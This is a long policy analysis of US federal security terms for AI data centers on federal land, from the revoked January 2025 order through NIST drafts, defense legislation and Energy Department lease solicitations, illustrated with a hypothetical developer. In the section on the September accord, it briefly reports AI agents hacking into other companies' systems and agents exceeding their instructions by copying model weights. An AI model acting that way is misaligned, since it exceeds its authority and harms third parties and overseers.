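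Much of the technical work continued. CAISI was to develop guidelines for securing AI systems, sign voluntary agreements with developers, and test models for dangers in areas such as cybersecurity and biological and chemical weapons. Lutnick placed more emphasis on competition with other countries. The center would assess foreign AI systems, look for backdoors in them, and oppose foreign regulation it considered burdensome to American companies.

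This mandate was compatible with the January order. The two were quite close in one respect, since AISI's evaluations of publicly available models could already have included foreign ones. The testing agreements would have been less compatible, because a lease would have made them compulsory and Lutnick wanted voluntary ones.

The order still named AISI, but AISI's duties under it would presumably have passed to the renamed center, and they remained in force for only seven more weeks. Commerce had little reason to hurry, since the lease standards had no deadline and there were no leases to put them in.

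### Why Trump revoked the January order

Trump revoked the January order on 23 July 2025, in section 4 of the July order, *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (Federal Register, 2025). The section is a single sentence and gives no reason. The administration gave one in a White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure*, saying that Biden's order would have burdened developers with "pages of DEI and climate requirements".

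The climate part of this complaint is accurate, given the clean-power rule. The reference to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) is much harder to match to the text. In the section on federal sites, the word "diversity" appears only in a passage about where to drill for geothermal energy, where it refers to geology. Officials may have meant the labor standards, the protections for nearby communities or the preference for at least one group of smaller companies.

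Neither the July order nor the fact sheet explains why Trump also revoked the security terms. He could have revoked the clean-power rule and kept the standards clause, as the Foundation for American Innovation had more or less suggested. Most likely, officials disliked the energy and social terms and found it easier to revoke the whole order than to edit it. Some may also have seen the security terms as another burden, since Trump said in the July order that easing federal regulation of data centers would be a priority.

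The administration supported security requirements in other AI policies but attached none to the federal land. On the same day, Trump signed Executive Order 14320, on exporting American AI. Groups of companies that want government support under it must describe their measures "to ensure the security and cybersecurity of AI models and systems", according to Counsel Stack. This is similar to the security plan that Biden wanted from bidders for federal land. The AI Action Plan, also published that day, called for security standards for some data centers.

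### What the July order put in place of the security terms

The July order mentions security several times, but mostly as a reason for building data centers. In section 1, Trump calls AI infrastructure essential to national security and promises to use federal land for "the prosperity and security of the American people". Section 3 requires agencies to look for existing financial support for projects, "consistent with the protection of national security". Neither passage requires companies to take security measures.

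Protecting national security is only one of four ways a project can qualify, so the definition does not require it. A developer that commits $500 million or adds more than 100 megawatts of demand also qualifies, and any serious AI data center would meet at least one of those two thresholds.

Only section 9(b), which covers military land, comes close to setting a security condition for leases. It makes them "subject to security and force protection considerations". Force protection means protecting military personnel and facilities from attack, so the phrase is mainly about keeping the base safe from the data center and its visitors. A secretary could read "security" to include protecting model weights, but doesn't have to. Section 9(a), which covers Energy Department land, has no equivalent phrase.

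| Subject | January order | July order |
|---|---|---|
| Standards for leases | Cyber, supply-chain and physical standards chosen by Commerce | No standards named; general security considerations on military land |
| Computing hardware | Regulations using FedRAMP High, with penalties | No requirement |
| Investors | Reports on funding, and a power to exclude people or money | No requirement; on Energy and Interior land, officials consult Commerce about which sponsors to approve |
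| Model testing | Agreement with AISI and recurring national-security assessments | No requirement |
| Government access to models | Commitment to provide it for national-security uses | No requirement; military leases should support the department's "mission needs" |

The government gave up these terms when it had more to offer in return. Biden had expected companies to pay for everything, but Trump told the Commerce Department to set up financial support for qualifying projects, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what the projects produce. A company that might turn down federal land to avoid an air-gap requirement would be more reluctant to do so if it also meant losing a large loan. Commerce could have made security a condition of the money, as it had for semiconductor factories, but the July order doesn't direct it to.

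### Leases and regulations that never came

The hardware regulations were due by 14 January 2026, but Trump revoked the order almost six months earlier, on its 190th day. The secretary could still have written similar rules if a statute allowed it, but was no longer instructed to.

The long deadline made the rules easier to drop, because the secretary had not finished them when the order was revoked. Revoking an order doesn't normally cancel regulations that a department has already issued under a statute, so the administration would have had to withdraw finished rules separately. That might not have taken long, but someone would have had to decide publicly that data centers on military bases did not need the extra protection. Even if issued, the rules would have had nothing to regulate at first, because the Defense Department had not leased any land for a frontier data center.

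The evidence suggests that no agency signed a lease under the January order, though none appears to have said so outright. The order required applicants to win a competition for a lease, and neither department held a competition. Later reports fit this account. Breaking Defense's *Air Force offers federal land for private-sector AI data centers* called the Air Force's October 2025 offer the Defense Department's first concrete step under the July order. In DefenseScoop's *Army looks to lease out land on 4 military installations*, an Army spokesperson said in early 2026 that a data center lease from the competition then under way would be the first of its kind on an Army installation.

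A signed lease would have protected the security terms best, because it is a contract and would normally have stayed in force after Trump revoked the order. But even if both departments had met every deadline, a company selected on 30 June would have had only 23 days to negotiate a lease before the revocation. Alder would almost certainly still have been negotiating the draft.

The departments could still set security terms after Trump revoked the order, because that power came from the leasing statutes, several of which he cites in his July order. On 24 July, according to the law firm Pillsbury, the Energy Department named the first four sites it would offer. It could therefore have asked for everything in Biden's standards clause at that point.

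## Federal security standards for AI data centers after the revocation

Trump's administration kept working on the security of AI data centers after he revoked the January order, and in one respect its goal was more ambitious than Biden's. But most of the new rules concern AI that the government buys or uses, and nearly all the measures for private developers are voluntary. None of the main measures of the next 17 months would by itself have required a company like Alder to protect a commercial model's weights on leased federal land.

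### The AI Action Plan's high-security data centers

The AI Action Plan, published on the day of the revocation, calls for high-security data centers for the military and intelligence agencies. GovCIO Media's *White House Unveils AI Action Plan to Secure Global Dominance* quotes the plan as saying these must be "resistant to attacks by the most determined and capable nation-state actors". This goal is much clearer than the January order's, which named no attacker. It corresponds roughly to SL5, the top of RAND's scale.

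The AI Action Plan recommends "new technical standards" for AI data centers. According to the American National Standards Institute's *White House Releases New AI Action Plan* (2025), the Defense Department, the intelligence community, the National Security Council and NIST were to lead the work, with CAISI taking part. Biden's order had put the Commerce Department in charge and required it only to consult the Director of National Intelligence. Sharing the lead gives more say to the people who know most about foreign attackers, but it makes it less clear who is responsible if the standards are late.

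The plan recommends actions to agencies and places no legal duty on companies, and its data center standards are for government work. Suppose Alder trains a model on leased land and an intelligence agency runs a copy in one of the new high-security data centers. The standards would protect that copy and the secrets the agency gives it, but a foreign state that wanted only the model could steal the original from Alder. The January order's standards clause would have covered the original, though probably with weaker protection.

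The plan also encourages developers to release open-weight models, which anyone can download. One reason, according to AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), is that many businesses and governments have sensitive data they cannot send to the vendor of a closed model. This policy is compatible with guarding the weights that companies keep private, but it means the administration does not regard every copy of a strong model outside a secure building as a failure.

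### NIST's draft of July 2026

A year later, on 27 July 2026, Guo and Tomlinson published an analysis for NIST and CAISI, the first public draft to take up the plan's recommendation. They conclude that there are still no established standards, guidelines or best practices specifically for AI data centers. The comment period closed on 25 September, and no final version appears to have followed by December.

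Guo and Tomlinson start from NIST's work on high-performance computing, the supercomputers that scientists use for large simulations. *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), a draft that adapts general security controls to such machines, is part of that work. NIST released it in May 2025, while the January order was still in force. Staff at Los Alamos and Sandia, two of the laboratories whose land the Energy Department was offering, helped write it. The draft would have been a sensible source for lease standards, but no one was writing leases.

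The 2026 draft divides an AI data center into four zones:

- the computing zone, where chips keep weights in memory while training or running a model;
- the storage zone, which holds datasets and models;
- the access zone, through which users, customers' queries and outside data enter;
- the management zone, from which administrators configure the machines and watch for intruders.

This fits Alder's site better than a general cloud baseline because it directs attention to weaknesses that matter in a training cluster. For example, each server contains a baseboard management controller, a separate processor that lets administrators restart or reconfigure the machine remotely and works independently of the operating system. An attacker who controls it may be able to alter the software that starts the server, and could then keep access even after Alder reinstalls everything else.

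The draft also deals with tenants, which the January order handled badly. When one company rents computing power from another, the model's owner wants to protect its weights from the operator's staff as well as outside thieves, the data center's operator wants to keep out malicious code, and users want their data kept private. Guo and Tomlinson suggest confidential computing, which can keep data isolated even from the operator. They also warn that a chip may hold remnants of one tenant's data when the next tenant starts work.

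Another threat in the draft is distillation, in which someone sends a model huge numbers of queries and trains a smaller model on the answers. The copy is usually worse than the original, but the attacker doesn't need access to the weights, so locks and encryption don't help. Guo and Tomlinson recommend logging queries and answers to detect such attacks. Logging would matter much more at a site that serves customers than at one that only trains models.

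The draft sets no security requirements for model weights, although Guo and Tomlinson call model theft a major threat and say that setting such requirements is of great importance. They mention that some high-security data centers can limit the rate at which data enters and leaves, but they don't suggest a number. A lease that required Alder to comply with this draft would give officials little to check. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) would be easier to enforce because it lists 262 controls, but it is privately funded research and not a federal standard.

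The draft also covers only the computing environment. Guo and Tomlinson leave the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff to a related effort. This division is awkward for federal land, because walls and guarded entrances are among the easiest things for a landlord to specify. FAI had found a similar gap in existing standards, which rarely require enough protection against the faint signals that computers emit, except at sites that handle classified work.

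By law, NIST's guidelines do not apply to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence work, unless the officials responsible for those systems approve. This makes the draft less useful for the Action Plan's original purpose, because many of the machines in the new military and intelligence data centers would presumably be national security systems. Private companies may use the guidelines voluntarily.

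Voluntary NIST guidance can later become mandatory. The law firm Wiley, in an alert republished as Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* (2026), expects procurement rules or contracts to incorporate the final document, as federal purchasing rules and FedRAMP did with NIST's general control catalogue. The Defense and Energy Departments could also include it in leases, but the draft contains no instruction to do so.

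According to the same alert, one kind of rule is already mandatory, a ban by agencies on certain foreign-made equipment used in data centers. A ban could keep a suspect network device out of Alder's building, no matter who owned the land. It would replace a small part of the January order's supply-chain standards, but it would not specify how Alder should protect its weights from an engineer or a hacker.

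### Security rules for the Defense Department's own AI

The closest thing to a binding replacement is Section 1513 of the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025. It requires the Secretary of Defense to "develop a framework for the implementation of cybersecurity and physical security standards", according to Nextgov's *Defense authorization bill includes billions for cyber, intelligence matters* (2025). The framework covers AI and machine-learning technologies that could create risks for the department. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* describes it as a set of procurement requirements, so it should apply to private companies through their contracts to sell AI to the department.

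Only Congress can repeal Section 1513, which gives it a clear advantage over the January order. The content of the framework still depends heavily on officials. According to AGORA's summary in *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), the secretary has to weigh costs against benefits when tailoring the requirements, so a secretary who thinks strong security is too expensive could write lenient requirements.

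The neighboring section 1512 requires a policy on cybersecurity and governance for all AI used within the department. The policy must address risks including data poisoning, counterfeit parts and unauthorized access. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gives a 180-day deadline for the policy, which fell on 16 June 2026, and a deadline of 31 August 2026 for a report on threats and protective measures. A serious policy on unauthorized access to AI or a serious procurement framework would have to cover model weights.

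Neither section looks designed for land leases. If Alder rented part of an Army base and sold the Army nothing, the procurement requirements would probably not apply, because Alder would be a tenant and not a supplier. If it also sold the Army access to a model running at the site, the purchase contract could apply the requirements to that model. The Army might then have a strong claim over the security of the servers running the model but none over the training cluster in the next hall. The consequences of a breach would depend on the purchase contract, since the lease would be a separate agreement.

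A House Armed Services subcommittee draft for fiscal year 2027 proposed a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities at the Defense Department, and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly. Their titles suggest that both would serve the department's own use of AI. A reporting program could still be valuable, since the January order had not called for one.

### The order and memorandum of June 2026

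On 5 June 2026 Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs the use of AI by the military and intelligence agencies. It replaced National Security Memorandum 25, which the January order had referred to in its first principle. According to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026), one of its aims was to harden AI systems against foreign theft and manipulation.

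Trump gave officials 90 days, until 3 September, to write a plan for the computing power that these agencies need. The plan should include commissioning AI facilities with "appropriate high security requirements", which extends the Action Plan's idea. Officials had until 3 October to develop baseline AI security practices, which senior White House officials would review before publication. Both tasks concern the government's own national-security work.

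Section 4(c) is more relevant to Alder. It directs the Defense and Energy Departments, the Director of National Intelligence and the National Security Agency (NSA) to partner with "willing" companies to secure the most advanced American AI, including against distillation. The agencies may share intelligence on threats, help vet staff, and improve the physical and cyber security of data centers. A draft of the FY2026 defense act had already included a similar partnership, according to GovWin IQ's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act*.

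Such a partnership could do more for Alder than the January order in one important way, since government investigators are more likely than a commercial firm to spot a foreign agent on Alder's staff. But Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* interprets the partnerships as voluntary, and the word "willing" leaves little room for another reading, so the companies that most need help may not ask for it.

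The memorandum requires agencies, as far as the law allows, to end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate its policies, although agencies can grant waivers of up to a year. One policy calls for rigorous measures to protect the confidentiality and integrity of AI systems that the national-security agencies use. A supplier with careless security could therefore lose its government contracts. But the provision covers contracts for particular government systems, so using it to evict Alder for leaving a commercial model's weights exposed would be hard to justify.

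Three days before the memorandum, Trump had signed Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). It includes a promise to protect American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its main provision on frontier models is about testing. Section 3 sets up a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners (AGORA, *Promoting Advanced AI Innovation and Security*, 2026). The director of the NSA decides which models the framework covers, using a classified process for assessing their cyber capabilities.

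This resembles the January order's agreement on model testing, except that no developer has to take part. Access is subject to "appropriate" requirements on cybersecurity and insider risk, which most likely protect the model while officials examine it and don't cover security at Alder's own data center. Section 3(c) says that nothing in the section authorizes mandatory licensing of AI models. This would not prevent a department from putting security terms in a lease, because those terms would be conditions for using federal land, not a license to build a model.

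Outsiders could not check how strict the framework was because the administration did not publish it. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported criticism from Representative Lori Trahan, who wants a civilian agency to oversee frontier AI so that the public can see and question its decisions. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked Trump in a coalition letter to release the framework. The January order's main security conditions were public, although the order might not have been more transparent about individual leases.

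### The September accord and later guidance

By autumn, attention had shifted from intrusions into AI companies to the risk of AI systems escaping control. OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked into other companies' systems, and on 29 September Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but did not sign, although both companies run very large data centers.

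The signatories promised four layers of control, which The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes at length. Each company is to monitor its models' capabilities and behavior, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent outside auditor, and put a board committee in charge of oversight. The first layer includes making sure that models don't hack into other systems. None of the four is about preventing theft of the model weights.

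The auditors could still improve security, because a company that has to show an outsider how it monitors a model during training may discover that too many people can copy the model. But the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. The companies agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices, and could add the protection of weights to the agenda.

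Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally enforceable. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary, and Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarizes its terms as the companies pressing ahead and policing themselves. If one of the six companies leased federal land, its promises would apply to the models it trained there, but the department that owned the land could not enforce them unless the lease repeated them.

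On 16 October, NIST, the NSA and CISA, the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, published ten voluntary practices for handling AI agents that exceed their instructions, including by copying model weights, according to The National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* (2026). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* links them to a separate recommendation in the Action Plan on responding to incidents. In November, NIST released *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), a draft classification of attacks on AI. It should help make terms consistent across future standards, but it does not set a standard for data centers.

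### Comparison with the January order

| Instrument | Whom it binds | Model weights | A commercial lessee on federal land | Consequences of a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January order, 2025 (revoked) | The two departments, and companies once they signed a lease | Explicitly covered | Covered through the lease and hardware regulations | Lease remedies, plus penalties under the regulations |
| AI Action Plan, July 2025 | No company; it guides agencies | Covered by implication at military and intelligence sites | Only if it hosts such work | None |
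| Defense act, sections 1512 and 1513, December 2025 | The Defense Department, and its AI suppliers through contracts | Probably covered in AI the department buys or uses | Probably only if it also sells AI to the department | Depends on the purchase contract |
| Executive Order 14409, June 2026 | Agencies; developers may volunteer | Possibly covered while the government has access | Only if it volunteers | Unclear, because the framework was unpublished as of September 2026 |
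| NSPM-11, June 2026 | National-security agencies | Covered in effect by partnerships to secure advanced AI | Only as a willing partner or a supplier | Repeat offenders can lose government contracts; no penalty for declining a partnership |
| NIST's data center draft, July 2026 | No company | Names theft as a threat but sets no specific requirements | Only if the lease adopts it | None by itself |
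| White House accord, September 2026 | Six companies, morally but not legally | Not among the four layers of control | Only if it signed | No legal penalty |

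## Security terms and progress at the Energy Department sites

The Energy Department's request for proposals at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, is the best public evidence of what it now asks of companies on its land. Bidders must submit a security plan and pass a review for foreign influence, but the department names no security standard in the request and doesn't mention model weights. OpenAI has agreed to use a campus in Ohio that will be partly on the department's land, and no security terms for that land are known.

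The department chose its first four sites on 24 July 2025, the day after Trump signed the July order. Its announcement lists Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation, the Savannah River Site in South Carolina and the Paducah Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a former uranium-enrichment plant in Kentucky. Energy Secretary Chris Wright compared the effort to the Manhattan Project and gave national security as one reason for it. The department issued a separate solicitation for each site, the first in September and the last at the end of October.

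### Open land at Oak Ridge

The Department of Energy issued *Request for Proposal No. DE-ORR-0037830* (2025) on 30 September, with responses due by 1 December. It covers about 245 acres in two places. Site Area A is 95 acres immediately west of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, for data centers only. Site Area B offers up to 150 acres at a former uranium-enrichment plant, for data centers or power plants.

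Site Area A is next to a national laboratory but outside its fence, and a state highway runs through it. The department describes it as having "no site-specific security protocols or access restrictions". The adjacent land is controlled and has patrol roads. Site Area B, which the department describes the same way, is even more exposed because a company there would share roads with its neighbors, and a history museum beside the site receives visitors every day.

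If Alder leased Site Area A, it would therefore have to provide most of its own physical protection. Under section 3.3(g), the department can make a lessee pay for a fence, but only where officials consider one necessary. They could instead accept a "boundary demarcation", which might be little more than a line of posts. Alder could not use any barrier to keep the department out in an emergency.

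### The security plan

Section 4.4.2(f) requires every bidder to propose a plan for reducing "cyber, physical, supply chain, and other security risks". The January order's standards clause also covers the first three. The department expects to refine the plan with each winner "based on existing standards", taking into account the company's planned activities on the site and the site's needs.

It doesn't say which standards apply, so officials could hold Alder to FedRAMP High, NIST's general controls, or a commercial certificate that most large data centers already have. Under the January order, the Commerce Department would have chosen standards for all the sites after consulting the Director of National Intelligence. At Oak Ridge, each company negotiates its own plan, so two neighbors could have quite different obligations.

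The Oak Ridge process is stricter than the January order in other ways. It requires a security plan, which the order let the secretaries leave out of a solicitation. The order's list of lease terms didn't include a right to inspect security, but the department says it will review and monitor security at Oak Ridge for the life of the lease. It says it can ask for changes to the plan when it finds a risk, and may terminate the lease if a serious risk can't be reduced enough.

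These powers could be useful if, for example, researchers discovered in 2029 that a common network device lets attackers into training clusters. The department could ask Alder to replace the device without waiting for a new regulation. But officials would first have to know that Alder used it, and the request doesn't specify who will carry out the reviews, how often, or with how much access to the company's systems.

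A good security plan would also do little to help a company win. It is one of 17 parts of the "project plan", which is one of the two least important of the five selection factors. The most important are the return to the government and the bidder's finances. Alder could probably have won with a generous rent and a mediocre security plan. A terrible plan might still have disqualified its bid, because the department can exclude a proposal with an unacceptable risk in any factor. Officials also consider a bidder's willingness to follow the site's security requirements, under a factor that carries more weight than the project plan.

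The timing is better than under the January order, whose hardware regulations might have come out after Alder had designed its building. The department expects Oak Ridge lessees to spend six to 18 months on development, then one to two years on construction. If the two sides agree on the security plan early in development, it can still affect the walls, cable routes and machine hall layout.

The first version of the plan may be vague, though, because proposals are subject to the Freedom of Information Act, which lets the public request government records. Companies can mark material as confidential, but the department makes the final decision about release. It advises them to leave out critically sensitive details, and a sensible security chief would therefore not detail Alder's weak points in the proposal.

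### Terms for the lease

Appendix I of the request is titled as a draft ground lease for Site Area A, but the copy posted by FedScoop, a news site covering government technology, has only a heading and a sentence about the appendix's purpose. The table therefore covers the request without the draft lease, which may contain security terms that appear nowhere else in the document. The final lease could add more.

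| Subject | What the request contains | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber security | Cyber risks in the security plan, with continuing reviews | The standard, reporting of break-ins, limits on outgoing data |
| Physical security | Physical risks in the plan; department security requirements for construction; possibly a fence | Guards, entry checks, a building standard |
| Supply chain | Supply-chain risks in the plan; notice of certain foreign equipment | Checks on hardware when it arrives |
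| Staff access | A power to exclude individuals over foreign influence | Background checks, clearances, protection against insiders |
| Model weights | No explicit term | Encryption, the number of copies, who may read or move them |

Some of the general lease requirements could help fill these gaps. Government employees may enter the property at reasonable times, for any purpose consistent with the lessee's permitted use. The department could use this right to check Alder's locks and cameras. The right may not extend to examining the servers inside, so the lease should specify whether it does. Alder would also want to escort the inspectors, since any visitor to the machine halls could put the weights at risk.

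Subleases need the department's written approval, which it can withhold "for any justifiable reason". The January order's list of terms included no such approval right. If Alder wanted to rent one of its buildings to the start-up Birch, the department could insist that Birch protect its models too. But if Birch only rented chips by the hour, it would probably count as a customer, not a subtenant, and Alder might not need approval. Bidders have to explain who will use the data center, so officials should at least learn about the main customers before choosing a winner.

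The department treats the lease as a real-estate transaction, so the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the government's main set of purchasing rules, doesn't govern the request. Any AI security requirements the government adds to its purchasing rules therefore won't apply to Alder as a tenant unless the department also writes them into the lease.

The department's loan office can finance up to 80% of an eligible energy project, but the law restricts loan guarantees for projects that benefit from other federal support. One exception covers projects on federal land whose developers pay fair market rent entirely in cash. The department is otherwise willing to consider payment in kind, but a lessee relying on this exception could not offset its rent by guarding federal property or giving the laboratory free computing time.

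### The review for foreign influence

The request is far more specific about foreign influence than about computer security. Alder would have gone through the following steps:

1. It shows that it is eligible. It must be organized under American law and operate from premises in the country, with most of its ownership and control in domestic hands.
2. By submitting a proposal, it certifies that neither it nor any other project participant is an "entity of concern".
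3. It discloses its foreign connections and provides a separate disclosure for each participant. National laboratories and domestic government bodies don't have to, and universities answer only some of the questions.
4. Officials review the risk of undue foreign influence separately from the proposal's technical merit. They can request more information, ask for a person or company to leave the project, or reject the bidder.
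5. If Alder wins, the review continues for the life of the lease. Alder has 15 business days to update its disclosures after learning of a change, and the department can terminate the lease over a serious risk that nobody can adequately reduce.

The definition of an entity of concern comes from the CHIPS and Science Act. It covers organizations on several government lists, including the Commerce Department's Entity List and a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. The energy secretary can also designate anyone who poses an unmanageable threat to national security or an unmanageable threat "of theft or loss of United States intellectual property", which would include theft of a frontier model.

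The statutory ban quoted in the request is mostly about money. For example, the department may not give an entity of concern a grant, contract or loan of $10 million or more. Alder would be paying the department, so this part of the ban might never have applied to it. The certification in step 2 addresses this problem, and a clause in Appendix C goes further and would bar entities of concern from any part in the project. However, the appendix is titled "Possible Mandatory Clauses", and the department will decide which clauses to use after negotiating the details.

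This review is the closest remaining equivalent to the January order's power to exclude investors. If a foreign government's fund owned 8% of Alder, the company would still be eligible, but officials could ask it to remove the fund. The review allows no appeal, unlike the established process for foreign ownership, control or influence, so Alder would have less protection from an arbitrary decision.

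Appendix C also requires advance notice of nine kinds of events, including new directors, certain debts and investments linked to a "foreign country of concern", and technology transfers to such a country. If Alder planned to license its model to a company there, it would probably have to notify the department, because the clause covers technology in the same area as the project. This is the closest the request comes to a rule about model weights, but it covers only deliberate deals, not theft.

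The equipment clause is more useful against theft. Alder would have to give notice before using internet-connected equipment that comes from a country of concern or has source code written there. It would also have to report any entity from such a country that would have physical or remote access to the equipment after delivery. A maintenance company that can log in to a cooling controller may be able to reach more important systems from it, so the department would have good reason to object.

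But these duties only require notification, and they focus on one kind of danger. A hacker who broke in from abroad through an American supplier's account might not trigger any of them. Most of Alder's engineers would not be routinely scrutinized either, because the disclosures are about participating organizations. If officials happened to learn that a foreign intelligence service had recruited an engineer, they could ask Alder to remove her, but the request contains no staff checks that would help them find out.

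### Guarding the site and guarding the weights

Several of the Oak Ridge security terms mainly protect the department from its tenant, Alder. Alder may not harm "site security" or endanger people working there. Its construction must follow the department's security requirements, and its operations must not materially interfere with the laboratory's. These are reasonable demands from a landlord that owns nuclear facilities and a leading supercomputer, and they would make sense whatever Alder was building.

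Nearby guards and patrols might deter a burglar, but they would not stop someone who steals a researcher's login from copying the weights over the internet. Alder would need controls on access and outgoing data to prevent that, and the security plan may or may not include them.

Keeping the laboratory and its tenant, Alder, separate would help secure both. Alder has to arrange its own telecommunications, so an intruder in one network should not automatically have a path into the other. But the department also wants collaboration at Site Area A. It hopes the site can support the laboratory's own computing needs from as early as October 2028, and it has suggested a consortium of technology companies. Each shared system would be another connection for Alder to secure, and some of its users would not be Alder's employees.

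The department's objectives call for "secure and scalable infrastructure." An official concerned about model theft could cite this phrase when negotiating the security plan, but one concerned mainly with speed could read it as a request for reliable power and adequate fencing.

### The other three solicitations

| Site | Solicitation issued | Responses due | Land on offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho | 8 September 2025 | 7 November 2025 | About 100,000 acres |
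| Oak Ridge | 30 September 2025 | 1 December 2025 | About 245 acres |
| Savannah River | 30 September 2025 | 9 January 2026 | 3,103 acres in 10 tracts |
| Paducah | 31 October 2025 | 30 January 2026 | About 785 acres |

Public summaries of the other three solicitations don't describe their security terms. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, announced that it would judge Savannah River proposals on technology, finances and plans for permits (NNSA, 2025). *DOE opens the door to AI data centers and energy projects*, an account of the Idaho offer by the law firm Hogan Lovells, mentions "secure" computing facilities but focuses on electricity, water and financing.

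If an announcement doesn't mention security terms, that is only weak evidence that the request itself lacks them. The Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025), which announced the Oak Ridge request, lists the same three criteria as the Savannah River announcement and omits the security plan, even though the Oak Ridge request requires one.

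According to Perkins Coie's *Department of Energy Solicits Proposals for AI Data Centers and Co-located Power*, all four solicitations describe the purpose of the lease in the same words and invite the same three types of project. The department probably started from a common template, so the other sites may well require a similar security plan. But different offices ran the competitions, and each could have changed the template. Perkins Coie also cites a seventh amendment to the Idaho solicitation, issued two days before the deadline, so an accurate early summary might not match the final terms.

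Alder would need different security plans for different sites. Oak Ridge bidders could choose land beside a museum, while Idaho offered more than 150 square miles. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025) described the Idaho solicitation as the first under Trump to use federal land this way. Alder could leave a wide empty zone around an Idaho data center, making intruders easier to spot and faint signals from the computers harder to pick up. But according to Hogan Lovells, the department would not supply a fiber connection there, so Alder would depend on an outside network company and have to protect a long line across open country.

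### Where the projects stood by December 2026

Oak Ridge has the most complete public security terms, but Portsmouth, in Ohio, is the only site with a named frontier developer. Portsmouth wasn't among the first four sites. The table gives the latest known status of each site. The most recent reports date from October for Portsmouth and from July and August for Savannah River and Paducah.

| Site | Developer | Federal land lease | Construction | Frontier developer named as user | Public security terms |
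|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth | SB Energy | Unclear | Start not confirmed | OpenAI | None known |
| Savannah River | Amentum, chosen to negotiate | Not signed when NNSA chose Amentum in July | No start reported | None named | A promise of security evaluations |
| Paducah | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | Unclear | Start not confirmed; completion expected in 2031 | None named; talks under way in August | None known |
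| Oak Ridge | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | Security plan and foreign-influence terms in the request |
| Idaho | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established | None known |

The department announced the Portsmouth project in March 2026. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese investment company SoftBank, is developing a campus there, on the site of another former uranium-enrichment plant and the surrounding land. NVIDIA (2026) announced on 17 August that it would exclusively supply the campus's computing equipment and that OpenAI would be the customer, under a 20-year lease from SB Energy. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Locks In Lease for Huge Data Center in Ohio* reports that OpenAI has signed the lease.

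NVIDIA gives the campus's capacity as eight "IT" gigawatts, presumably the power used by the computing equipment alone. Hindustan Times puts the deal at 10 gigawatts, which probably includes cooling and other overheads. By either measure, the campus would be far larger than the gigawatt-scale sites that the Biden White House promised.

OpenAI's lease is with SB Energy, so it doesn't show what the government requires. The department would need a separate agreement with SB Energy for the federal land. OpenAI would then, like Birch, be a tenant that might have no contract with the government. It has strong reasons to protect its own weights, and its lease may contain detailed security terms, but the department could enforce those terms only if its agreement with SB Energy gave it a way to.

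It also isn't clear which buildings will stand on federal land. According to Plant Services' *Nvidia secures AI compute capacity at data center campus in Ohio*, the campus spans private and federal land and should open in phases from 2028. WCPO's *Federal officials tout $33B energy investment, massive data center in Southern Ohio* places 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation on the former plant site. If the turbines go on federal land and the data halls on private land, the department's lease could be very strict and still not cover any servers. The January order's standards clause would have had much the same problem on a divided campus.

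In October, Assistant Energy Secretary Tim Walsh still described both the power plant and the data center as future projects, according to WCPO, though workers may have started preparing the land. He said no public money was involved. The department had no grant to withhold, so its influence over security would have to come mainly from the land and its help with the project.

SB Energy might not have been allowed to bid at Oak Ridge, where the rules require majority domestic ownership and control. Hindustan Times reports that SoftBank owns a majority of the company. Japan is a close American ally, so this ownership is hardly a sign of danger, and the Oak Ridge rules never applied to Portsmouth. But the case shows that the department hasn't necessarily used the Oak Ridge terms everywhere, even for a project this important.

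The user could change, too. According to Hindustan Times, if OpenAI withdrew, SB Energy would first look for another customer at the same price and then try to sell the site, and Nvidia would cover any shortfall in the site's value up to $105 billion once the first phase was complete. Under terms like those at Oak Ridge, the department could refuse a new tenant or owner that wouldn't protect its models. Lenders would want that decision to be quick and predictable, another reason to agree on the security requirements in advance.

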